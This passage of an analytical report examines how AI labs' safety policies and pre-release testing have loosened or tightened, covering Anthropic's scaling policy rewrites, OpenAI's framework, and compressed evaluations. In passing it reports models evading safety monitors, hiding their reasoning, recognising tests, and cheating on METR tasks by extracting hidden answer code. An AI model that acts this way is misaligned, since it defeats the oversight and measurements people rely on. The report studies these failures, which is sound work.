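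Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes an experiment by Peter Ditto and David Lopez, who told people that a saliva test would show whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Some people expected the test strip to turn green if they were healthy, and others if they were ill. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People hoping for green waited longer before they accepted the result.

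Labs can do the same thing with safety tests. Suppose a test catches a dangerous model 80% of the time. If the lab accepts a pass immediately but repeats a failed test up to twice, the chance that the dangerous model eventually passes rises from 20% to 49% (1 − 0.8³, if the runs are independent). This can happen without anyone lying. Each repeat may seem sensible because tests do go wrong, but it is a mistake to check only the unwelcome results.

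Expertise and careful analysis don't necessarily prevent this. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan writes that motives can steer slow, systematic thinking as well as gut reactions, and that expert scientists are at least sometimes affected. But Kunda found that wanting to be accurate makes people more likely to use the methods they think are best. The manager might therefore estimate the risk more carefully if the estimate had to satisfy someone who gained nothing from the release date.

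AI labs have financial motives that could distort their judgement. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing each other to stock market flotations that could value them in the trillions of dollars. But not everyone puts money first. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up his shares for a 1% better chance of a good outcome.

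David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's safety framework and oversaw safety reports for 12 launches, resigned over what he saw as a lack of care. The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’* quotes his complaint that the company "sprints from one launch to the next". OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

These accounts show pressure, but they don't show that anyone deceived themselves. To show that, a researcher would need records of how a team treated welcome and unwelcome results. Some people may recognise a shortcut at the time. Two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face incident, according to the New York Times report that Marcus (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. A LessWrong post, *reminder ai safety is also a behavioral economics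 problem*, argues that OpenAI knew it was cutting corners on safety tests and that the tests were simply tedious. The post is an outsider's opinion, but if it is right, teaching staff about bias would not have solved the problem.

### Do theories of drift suffer from hindsight?

Researchers who write about drift usually already know the outcome when they begin. Vaughan, Snook and Dekker all started with a disaster and worked back through the decisions before it. A large organisation makes thousands of decisions, and someone looking for the cause of a disaster can probably find a dozen that seem to lead to it. Fischhoff compares this kind of reasoning to solving a maze backwards, which can hide the ways someone starting at the entrance might have got lost.

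Careful writing doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Researchers have documented it in Wikipedia articles, which many people can check and correct (Meuer, 2022).

A researcher can partly answer the objection by using records made before the accident. The Nixon study could detect false memories only because it had people's original predictions. Alaska Airlines' greasing intervals and Leon Ray's 1977 objection to the shuttle's joints both come from such records, which nobody altered to fit the outcome.

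Whoever chose which records to write about already knew how events had turned out. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Before the event, the same signal is one of many that point in different directions.

A stricter test would hide the outcome from reviewers. Researchers could collect the maintenance histories of 40 aircraft parts, four of which later failed, and remove anything that revealed the failures. Reviewers would then pick the ten histories that showed the most drift. Random picks would include one of the four failed parts on average, and all four about once in 435 attempts. If the reviewers did no better than chance, theories of drift would be of little use for predicting accidents. The test would be hard to run because it needs equally good records for the 36 parts that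 never failed, and accident investigators have little reason to collect them.

Claims about drift at AI labs are easier to test fairly when people make them before an accident. Barkett and colleagues, for example, predict that harmful changes to safety policies will tend to follow competitive events. Researchers can check this without knowing what those changes lead to.

### Five questions to ask beforehand

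A lab can also examine a change before anyone knows its outcome. The research on drift and motivated reasoning suggests five questions:

1. Is there new evidence about the risk, or only about the cost?
2. Did a deadline set the timing?
3. Does another safeguard cover the gap?
4. How does the change compare with the original rule?
5. Would staff have accepted it a year earlier?

The manager who wants to read 100 logs knows how long the reading takes, but has much weaker evidence about the risk. Three releases with nothing new in the logs are compatible with a chance of up to 63% that the readers will find something next time, by the calculation used for the shuttle's 24 safe flights. The new model may also behave differently from the earlier ones. But if someone originally chose the number of logs because it was round, a lack of new evidence is a poor reason to keep it, and the lab should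 work out a better one.

Nobody suggested reading fewer logs until the release was a week away. The timing is a warning sign, but deadlines also draw attention to procedures that are wasteful. The manager could ask whether the lab would still want the change if the release slipped by a month. If it would, the lab can follow the old rule for this release and make the change afterwards, when nobody is in a hurry.

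The readers are there to find what the automatic monitor misses, so it can't replace them unless it has improved. The manager would probably say that the monitor covers the gap, which the lab could test by planting known examples of misbehaviour in the logs. A substitute that used to be good enough can also become too weak. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face incident showed isolated computing environments could not contain highly capable models on their own.

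The original rule turns out to have required 1,000 logs, and the lab cut this to 500 a year ago when it introduced the monitor. For a model that misbehaves in one run out of 200, the chance that the readers see an example has already fallen from over 99% to 92%, and the new proposal would cut it to 39%. This comparison is a little unfair to the manager, because the lab had no monitor when it wrote the original rule. The lab should compare all its safeguards then and now, although that is harder than comparing the number of logs.

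When the lab made the first cut, the head of testing wrote that 500 logs was the fewest that would make a useful sample, so staff would evidently have refused to cut the sample to 100 at the time. Without that note, they would have to rely on their memories, and the Nixon study suggests that people don't remember their earlier views accurately. Even if they would have refused a year ago, that doesn't prove the change is wrong now, since they may have learned something in the meantime, but in this case they have learned only that three releases went well.

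These answers give the lab good reason to read all 500 logs before this release, either by delaying the release or by borrowing readers from another team. The lab would still have an 8% chance of missing the problem with the backups. And if the model had been harmless, the extra reading would have found nothing and the manager would have seemed right.

The people answering the five questions may also be the people who want the change, and Kunda's work suggests that they will be good at finding acceptable answers. A dangerous change can also pass all five if nobody has imagined the danger.

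Another weakness is that the lab asks these questions only when someone proposes a change. Suppose it keeps its rule of reading 500 logs, but its next model misbehaves only once in 2,000 runs and does more damage each time. Nobody would ask the questions, because the rule hasn't changed, but the readers would have a 78% chance of seeing no examples of the misbehaviour.

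## Corrections and concessions in rewritten safety policies

The invented lab in the last section had only one old note to compare its proposal with. Outsiders have better records of real labs' changes, because the companies publish their safety frameworks and usually explain their revisions. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. OpenAI has issued two versions of its Preparedness Framework and is working on a third. The published reasons may be incomplete, but anyone can ask the same five questions about each change, which cover new evidence of risk, deadlines, other safeguards, the original rule, and whether staff would have agreed a year earlier.

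### Anthropic's first rewrite

Anthropic's first policy used a scale of AI Safety Levels, which Wiblin compared in the 80,000 Hours interview to the safety levels that biology labs use for dangerous diseases. Claude 3 needed only level 2. Level 3, or ASL-3, requires stronger defences against misuse and theft, and is meant mainly for models that could help someone with basic scientific training make a chemical or biological weapon. Under the original policy, Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models outgrew the protections, according to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

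In October 2024, Anthropic kept that promise but loosened many of the rules that supported it.

| Rule in 2023 | Rule from October 2024 | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Run full tests after three months of improvements to a trained model | Run them after six months | The shorter interval made teams put frequent tests ahead of better ones |
| Apply ASL-3 when a model shows a certain ability to copy itself and survive on its own | Test the model further and speed up work on stronger protections | Abilities at that level did not call for ASL-3 |
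| Use tests chosen in advance | Make a case that the model is far enough from the dangerous level | Fixed tests can miss new risks or overstate known ones |
| Keep a sixfold buffer in scale between the tested model and the danger | Estimate informally what further training would do | Nobody could predict the right buffer with confidence |
| Protect level 2 models against distillation, in which outsiders train a copy on a model's answers | No such requirement | Level 2 models were not yet dangerous enough |

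The rewrite tightened other rules. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research. It also began requiring reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards, and arranged for other staff and outside experts to comment on its assessments.

Anthropic published a list of its own lapses at the same time. It had finished its latest tests three days late. Some of the tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as taking the best of several attempts. In one area, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

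Anthropic then relaxed two of the rules it had broken. One was a three-month limit, which it had overrun by about 3% and now doubled to six months. This resembles how NASA came to treat the damage it observed as acceptable, but Anthropic had a reason unrelated to its own convenience, since staff were rushing the tests. It also kept a second trigger, which requires full tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods).

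The second trigger doesn't fully cover the gap, because a model can improve a lot without much more computing power. Six months later, OpenAI gave this as a reason for changing its own framework. It said advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before, so it was releasing better models more often. A six-month interval therefore leaves more progress untested than it would have in 2023.

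Most of the 2024 changes still look like corrections. A deadline may have played some part, since Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet a week later, but the company judged that the model needed only level 2 protections. Staff would presumably have refused the longer interval a year earlier, when they had just chosen the shorter one, but nobody had yet tried to keep to the shorter one. The loss of the buffer is more worrying. Anthropic was right that it couldn't calculate a buffer reliably, but uncertainty about how close a danger is could equally be a reason for a larger margin.

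### A narrower ASL-3

In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before it developed models at the level below. The promise had required it, for example, to define the level 4 tests before building a level 3 model. The company said that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups, and promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its protections. The same update added a threshold for models that could help a government's weapons programme.

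ASL-3 came into force with Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the security part of it.

The change concerned insiders, people with legitimate access such as employees. ASL-3 had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very skilled staff who work for a foreign government, willingly or under pressure. The new footnote also excluded skilled staff acting on their own and less skilled staff recruited by a government, so Anthropic no longer promised that its security would stop either group from stealing the weights.

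Anthropic argued that the danger from weapons comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that they are more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any request, than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so the company thought they hardly changed the risk. For models that can do AI research, the company worried mainly that the AI would sabotage it from inside, which has little to do with theft.

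The comparison with jailbreaks leaves out how long the access lasts. A company can fix a jailbreak but can't take back stolen weights. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance of a universal jailbreak that lasts a month, and a 0.5% chance that an insider publishes the weights, which then stay useful for three years. On average, each year of risk leads to 0.1 months of unguarded access from jailbreaks (0.10 × 1) and 0.18 months from theft (0.005 × 36), although theft is 20 times less likely. These figures are invented, and a thief might sell the weights to one buyer instead of publishing them, but the number of employees who could steal a model isn't enough to judge how much risk they pose.

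The argument about AI research is weaker. A government that stole a model capable of automating research could use it to catch up, whether or not the model ever sabotaged anyone. Some critics accepted the new standard for models that might help with weapons but thought it was too weak for models that could do research.

The change does badly on the question about evidence, because Anthropic reported nothing new about insiders and could have made the same argument seven months earlier, when it clarified which attackers ASL-3 covered. Two-person approval and the limits on outgoing data cover part of the gap, since both hinder insiders, but Anthropic no longer promised that its safeguards would be enough against a skilled one.

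The update made little practical difference if Anthropic could have met the old wording on 22 May, but otherwise it loosened a standard that would have delayed a release. A concession seems more likely, because a company that was sure of meeting the old standard would have had little reason to change it that week. The timing might still be innocent, since people check the wording of a standard most carefully just before they declare that they meet it.

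### Rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI made a different kind of change in April 2025, adding a clause that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

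The company presented the clause as a response to changes in the field. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks.

The clause's conditions are weakest when OpenAI would want to use it. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts at misuse and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 50%. OpenAI could let its figure fall to 55% and still be more protective than the rival. It could also argue that this adds little to the overall risk, because a determined attacker would already be using the rival's model. If every lab had such a clause, the others could weaken their safeguards almost to the level of the least careful lab. The duty to announce an adjustment is therefore the most useful of the four conditions, because it would let outsiders object.

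OpenAI released its o3 model the day after publishing the new framework. No rival's release had prompted the clause, and OpenAI didn't rely on it in its August 2026 account of how it was slowing development or in its safety overview for Astra. So far, the clause has only given OpenAI the option to weaken a safeguard.

The 2025 revision also immediately removed persuasion from the dangers OpenAI had to test for. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), the company's recent models had already reached "medium" risk in that category. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI could not have released a model rated any higher after safeguards.

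There is a reasonable case for the removal. OpenAI now tracks only capabilities that meet five criteria, one of which is that the harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy. Gradual damage to public debate doesn't fit that criterion well. The company also retained rules on persuasion outside the framework. But Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025, so at least one major lab evidently considered the risk large enough to track.

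OpenAI also tightened some rules in its revision. It made AI self-improvement a separate category and began to study whether models could hide their abilities during tests or undermine their safeguards.

Google DeepMind had already made its own promises depend on what its rivals did. Its first framework, in May 2024, described dangerous capability levels and possible protections but left much of the detail open. In February 2025, the company recommended a security level for each capability level and added an approach to models that might deceive their developers. It also described its protections as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that it might not adopt them unless other companies adopted similar ones. It argued that one company's protections do little for society if a comparable model is available elsewhere without them.

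Google and other companies had publicly promised to publish a framework before an AI summit in Paris, which opened six days after the revision. This deadline probably encouraged Google to write a more detailed document, so deadlines don't always work against safety. The condition about rivals attracted less attention than Anthropic's later retreat, perhaps because Google had promised less.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

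Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy began with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its protections kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, published on 24 February, replaced this with two lists. One contains the protections the company plans to put in place whatever its competitors do. The other contains measures it thinks every leading developer should take, but which it won't promise to take alone.

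The lists differ most for the most capable models. If AI could do the work of a top research team, or dramatically speed it up, Anthropic thinks a developer should make a strong argument that even the most powerful governments couldn't steal or misuse the AI to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also show that its own employees couldn't, "up to and including the company's CEO". A company could do everything on Anthropic's own list for the same models and still have weights that a government could steal. That list includes ambitious security research, records of all critical development work, and AI systems that search those records for signs of trouble.

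Three commitments depend on what competitors do:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- If every competitor with a comparable model can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their protections and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor introduces a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

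The first commitment is narrower than it sounds. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for slowing AI down in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports Amodei's view that only a few months often separate the leading American companies. A lab with a three-month lead could delay for about three months at most before the commitment lapsed.

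Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with new duties to publish information. It now issues Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals for its protections. The goals aren't binding, but the company says it will try not to weaken them merely because it can't meet them.

Anthropic's reason was that AI risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told Time that he didn't think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic had also hoped that its policy would lead to industry standards and laws. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* quotes the company's conclusion that only some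 of this had happened.

The rewrite came out on the day that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until the end of the week to relax its limits on military use of Claude. His demand probably didn't cause the rewrite, because those limits are in a different policy and at least part of the new material already existed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* dates one of the Roadmap's goals to 19 February, five days before the demand.

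A deadline in the old policy is a more plausible explanation. On 10 February, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. If they had, the company would have had to show how it had dealt with the risk that a model might pursue its own goals. It had already started publishing reports on that risk, so it wasn't avoiding this particular duty. But its models were approaching capabilities at which it might have had to stop under the old promise.

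This was a concession by the test of new evidence, because Anthropic had learned a lot about its competitors and about governments but did not argue that its models had become less dangerous. It acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which a careful company pauses while others keep going, "has not yet arisen". The Risk Reports help outsiders see a danger, but they can't hold back a model as a pause would. Joseph's answers in 2024 suggest that at least some senior staff would have rejected the change then.

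### Should a company keep such a promise alone?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi accepts that Anthropic was right to admit in advance that it would not keep its promises. But he argues that people had relied on those promises, and that breaking them makes it harder for labs and governments to trust one another.

Supporters of the rewrite can reply that Anthropic never promised to keep the policy unchanged. Earlier versions warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Karnofsky, who pushed for the rewrite, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake from the beginning.

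Anthropic's main argument depends on how much influence a careful lab has. Suppose a careful lab adds 1 unit of risk and two less careful rivals add 3 units each, for a total of 7. If the careful lab stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to 6. Stopping makes the world less safe only if the rivals' combined risk then rises by more than 1 unit, or about 17%.

That could happen if the careful lab had been restraining them. Amodei describes one way a lab might do this. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. He thinks this influence is stronger when Anthropic leads the field. However, he has a large stake in the answer, and the policy contains no estimate of how much risk the company's influence removes.

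The case for keeping the promise is that a safety commitment is useful only if it makes a company do something it wouldn't otherwise do. If the company drops the commitment once competitors make it hard to keep, it has gained trust and recruits from a promise it didn't keep. And if every lab may loosen its rules because the others might, they could all do so without any of them having behaved badly first. Since February 2026, all three companies' frameworks have allowed such loosening in some form.

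GovAI takes a position between the two. It would rather a company be honest about its limits than keep a commitment on paper that it won't follow. But it fears that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return.

Promises that depend on competitors require each lab to know what the others are doing, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether its own conditions apply. A lab acting alone could more easily keep a promise to delay for a limited time. It could commit to stopping for up to three months whenever its security fell short, which would set it back far less than a pause with no end. The rewrite instead dropped the pause of unlimited length and put no fixed pause in its place, except in cases that depend on competitors.

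### What happened to Wiblin's prediction

In 2024, Wiblin predicted that a lab unable to meet its own security promise would reluctantly loosen it, and Joseph answered that the lab should pause instead. Wiblin was largely right about the policy, since Anthropic moved protection against the most powerful governments from its own commitments to its recommendations for the industry, before it had a model that required it to choose between loosening the promise and pausing. The May 2025 change to ASL-3 may be a smaller example, if Anthropic couldn't meet the old wording.

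Joseph also turned out to be partly right, because Anthropic has since slowed down without a rule requiring it to. It paused some reinforcement learning in the summer of 2026 and postponed training its next model from November to January to strengthen its security and alignment work. Mathur reports that it moved more than 100 additional employees to these projects and had fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

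Anthropic's six-week delay is good evidence that a company can act alone even when it loses ground to competitors. When the leading companies are three months apart, six weeks is about half the gap. OpenAI had also paused training in August, so competitors were not racing ahead as steadily as Anthropic had feared in February. But a company can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes, and this one doesn't show what Anthropic would do if security took two years instead of six weeks. Amodei still considers a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable.

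In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi describes how Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, listed the February rewrite among his reasons to doubt Anthropic. Amodei replied with a list of choices that had cost the company money, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Both lists can be accurate, since Amodei's shows that Anthropic often puts safety ahead of revenue and Calvin's concern is that it no longer has to.

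Joseph liked the original policy because it measured the company by results. In his words, the test was "Did we succeed?" and not "Did we try?" The Roadmap's goals are closer to the second, though some are demanding. For example, Anthropic wanted its own staff and systems to become at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. In October 2026 it announced that it had met this goal almost three months early.

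Wiblin concluded in 2024 that such policies would eventually have to become law, with outside groups or auditors in charge. Amodei now proposes much the same thing, including compulsory risk assessments, independent testing, and regulators who could block the release and internal use of a dangerous model.

### A threshold that Anthropic revised and then crossed

Anthropic has changed its policy four more times since February, and some of the changes made the policy stricter. In April 2026, Anthropic let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In July, the company required itself to disclose whenever it removed something from the public version of a report.

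In July Anthropic also loosened a rule that had let all staff with ordinary security clearance read the full Risk Reports. It must now give the full text to at least 200 employees and a lightly edited version to the rest. Anthropic explained that some of the material was very sensitive and that the company was growing. This is a good security reason, since a larger staff means more people who might leak. But the policy relies on employees to object if the public version of a report is misleading, and fewer of them can now compare it with the full text.

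The most suspicious change concerned the threshold for automated AI research. Crossing it brings extra duties, including an outside review if the public version of a report leaves out important information. One way to cross it is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. In April, Anthropic clarified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In the company's example, if models would normally gain the equivalent of a ninefold increase in scale in a year, crossing the threshold would take the equivalent of an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in the same time. In the change log, Anthropic describes the April revisions as mostly clarifications but concedes that this one involved "some substantive changes".

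In July, Anthropic added that the threshold wouldn't count as crossed if progress only kept its old pace. Suppose research was getting harder and would have slowed to half its old speed, but AI tools doubled that speed. The tools would have had a large effect, but overall progress would be no faster than before, so it wouldn't show the runaway acceleration that the threshold was meant to detect.

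Both revisions ruled out readings under which Anthropic would have crossed the threshold sooner, and it made them as its models were approaching that threshold, so they look like attempts to delay crossing it. But on 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't crossed the threshold by itself. A company trying to avoid the threshold could have waited for clearer evidence, so the announcement makes the revisions look more like honest attempts to clarify a threshold that is hard to define.

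### OpenAI's framework after Astra

OpenAI's 2025 framework had one rule much like Anthropic's old promise. If a model reached the Critical level in hacking, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the new version, said that the company hadn't yet worked out how it would respond to such a model and that the framework was not much of a commitment.

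Sixteen months later, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the Critical level. It confirmed this in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, and released the model two days later, 27 days after the initial decision.

Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends largely on the word "specified". OpenAI stopped many Astra jobs, but not all. The framework doesn't say how long a halt must last, and OpenAI decides when its safeguards are good enough. A company in a hurry could therefore comply by writing adequate requirements quickly. OpenAI did much more than the text of the rule required.

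OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists several safeguards for Astra, including encryption of saved versions of the model, monitoring of all its tool use, and an alignment test it must pass before staff can use it. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as with the previous model. But OpenAI's models were becoming harder to monitor as the company relied more on monitoring. Astra was better than the previous model at controlling what it revealed in its written reasoning, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to.

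On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework. Most of it dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI said that upcoming models needed a broader approach, with safeguards throughout training as well as before release. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) found the timing odd because of reports, which OpenAI disputes, that the company had broken up its preparedness team.

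The April 2025 version still appears to be in force. In November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its current safeguards from research to release but doesn't replace the framework. OpenAI's practice is now stricter than its written rules, the reverse of the drift that Snook described. The new framework could turn the stricter practice into a commitment. Until it does, OpenAI could relax many of its new safeguards without changing the April 2025 version.

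## Shorter safety testing before release

A lab can leave its safety framework unchanged and still give its testers less time. Outsiders find this harder to judge than a rewritten policy because they have no old and new text to compare. The lab may be doing the same work faster, or it may be skipping some of it. Most public reports give only the number of days spent on testing, so readers can't tell which happened.

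### What testers have reported

The best-known report appeared in the Financial Times on 11 April 2025, five days before OpenAI released its o3 model. The newspaper, citing eight people familiar with the matter, wrote that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the short deadlines applied to both the company's own staff and outside groups. GPT-4, released in 2023, had been tested for six months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

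The testers knew how long they had the model and what they hadn't finished, but an outside group couldn't see what OpenAI's staff tested before or after its turn. The comparison may also exaggerate the change if the six months covers all the testing of GPT-4 and the "days" cover only one group's testing of o3.

Another part of the report is better evidence that testing had become less thorough, because it concerns missing results, which greater efficiency would not explain. OpenAI had promised special tests for misuse, such as help with biological weapons. These tests involve fine-tuning a model, or giving it extra training, to find out how dangerous someone could make it. They need custom data and outside experts. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relays the newspaper's finding that OpenAI had run these tests only on older, less capable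 models. The company's safety report on o3-mini gave a result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o but none for any newer model.

Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had balanced speed and thoroughness well. OpenAI had automated many of its tests and pointed out that no common standard required fine-tuning.

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported similar complaints in July 2026. Some testers said they had far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits. The complaints concerned frontier companies in general, so they don't show that OpenAI had shortened its testing further. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". That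 gives testers a reason to keep quiet about bad arrangements, though they also have an interest in asking for more access.

### What a lab can speed up

Automated tests are the easiest to shorten, because a lab can divide them among more chips. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, reports that an automated search for universal jailbreaks used over 700,000 GPU hours. That would take one chip about 80 years, but 10,000 chips could finish it in about 70 hours. A few days of automated testing can therefore include far more attempts than several months of manual testing.

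Some of the newer automated tests are also more informative. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues argue in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) that most tests reveal little about how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. The tests cover too few situations, the situations aren't typical, and models can usually tell they are being tested.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to test a new model on recent conversations from users who allow the company to use their data. Software removes the old model's last answer from each conversation, has the new model write another, and checks the new answers for misbehaviour. OpenAI tried this on several models. For GPT-5.4, it recorded its predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour before the release and compared them with real use afterwards. Across all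 the models, the typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or about 7, and some predictions were much less accurate. The models also seemed unable to recognise the test. GPT-5.2 judged 5.1% of the simulated conversations to be tests, compared with 5.4% of the real ones.

The method can't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. For example, a fault that appears once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

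A lab can also save time by running its biology and hacking tests in parallel, or by reusing old results. Reuse is reasonable when a new model is only slightly more capable than the last one. It would not have been a good reason to skip the fine-tuning tests in 2025, because a result for GPT-4o is weak evidence of how capable someone could make a better model by fine-tuning it.

### What still takes time

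Experts can't always draw out a model's hidden abilities on a schedule. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*.

Suppose that a team takes 60 days on average to find a certain ability and is equally likely to find it on any day. Its chance of finding the ability within *t* days is about

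1 − e^(−*t*/60)

which gives 11% after a week and 95% after six months. Ten teams working for a week would have a 69% chance, the same as one team working for 70 days, but only if they worked independently. In practice, ten teams would probably try many of the same ideas first, and some ideas occur to people only after others have failed.

Understanding a strange result can also take longer than producing it. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, with length measured by how long a person takes. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

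| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours |

When METR excluded the cheating, the plausible range was 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures reliable. It still concluded, based partly on the general trend in AI and on scores OpenAI had supplied, that the model was below OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. With more time, METR might have designed tasks that were harder to cheat on. But to check whether future models were learning to evade OpenAI's monitoring, it would also have needed deep access to the company's internal systems.

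In 2025, experts at CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought attackers couldn't use them. After further analysis, they found a way to combine the flaws with another weakness in an attack that worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). If they had stopped at their first conclusion, they would have reported the two flaws as harmless.

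Outside review also takes time because the lab has to act on the advice. When OpenAI was preparing to release its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, it asked outside experts to review its fine-tuning tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes several weeks of exchanges, after which OpenAI changed the tests. If the reviewers had finished the day before the release, OpenAI could have published their comments but would not have had time to change the tests.

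Some reviews have become longer. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks in the summer of 2026. In November, Apollo Research arranged for six people to work inside the company for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Thezvi calls this an improvement but argues that it falls short of Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

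### Testing an earlier version

Testers can gain time by starting on a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, while the lab continues to improve the model. OpenAI has given outside groups early checkpoints since GPT-4. A former technical employee criticised the practice in the Financial Times report, and OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released.

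Even if that is usually true, later training can make a model better at hacking, change which requests it refuses, or teach it to recognise tests. The lab may also give the finished model new tools, and a model that can run programs to try an attack is more dangerous than one that can only describe it.

The sensible approach is to run the slow tests on a checkpoint and then repeat a sample of them on the final version. If both versions misbehave in 20 of 400 runs, the lab can be fairly confident that the rate hasn't risen by more than about three percentage points. This works less well for rare behaviour, because a final version that never misbehaves in 400 runs could still misbehave in as many as 0.75% of tasks, or 7,500 in a million.

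METR received the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI doesn't always limit outside testers to checkpoints. But labs also update models after release. OpenAI's comparison figures for older models came from recent versions, and it warned that the figures might differ slightly from those it published at launch.

### The rising cost of tests

A model can answer a multiple-choice question in seconds, but testers have to let it run for hours to find out whether it can carry out an attack that takes many hours. They also need many attempts because the model's behavior varies. Axios reports that such tests are becoming too expensive for some of the people who build them.

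Usage limits make a short testing period worse. Suppose a set of tests needs 6,000 hours of model time. A group that can run 50 copies of the model at once will finish in five days. With ten copies it needs 25 days, so if the lab releases the model after a week, the group will have done 28% of the work. Raising the limit would fix this without delaying the release.

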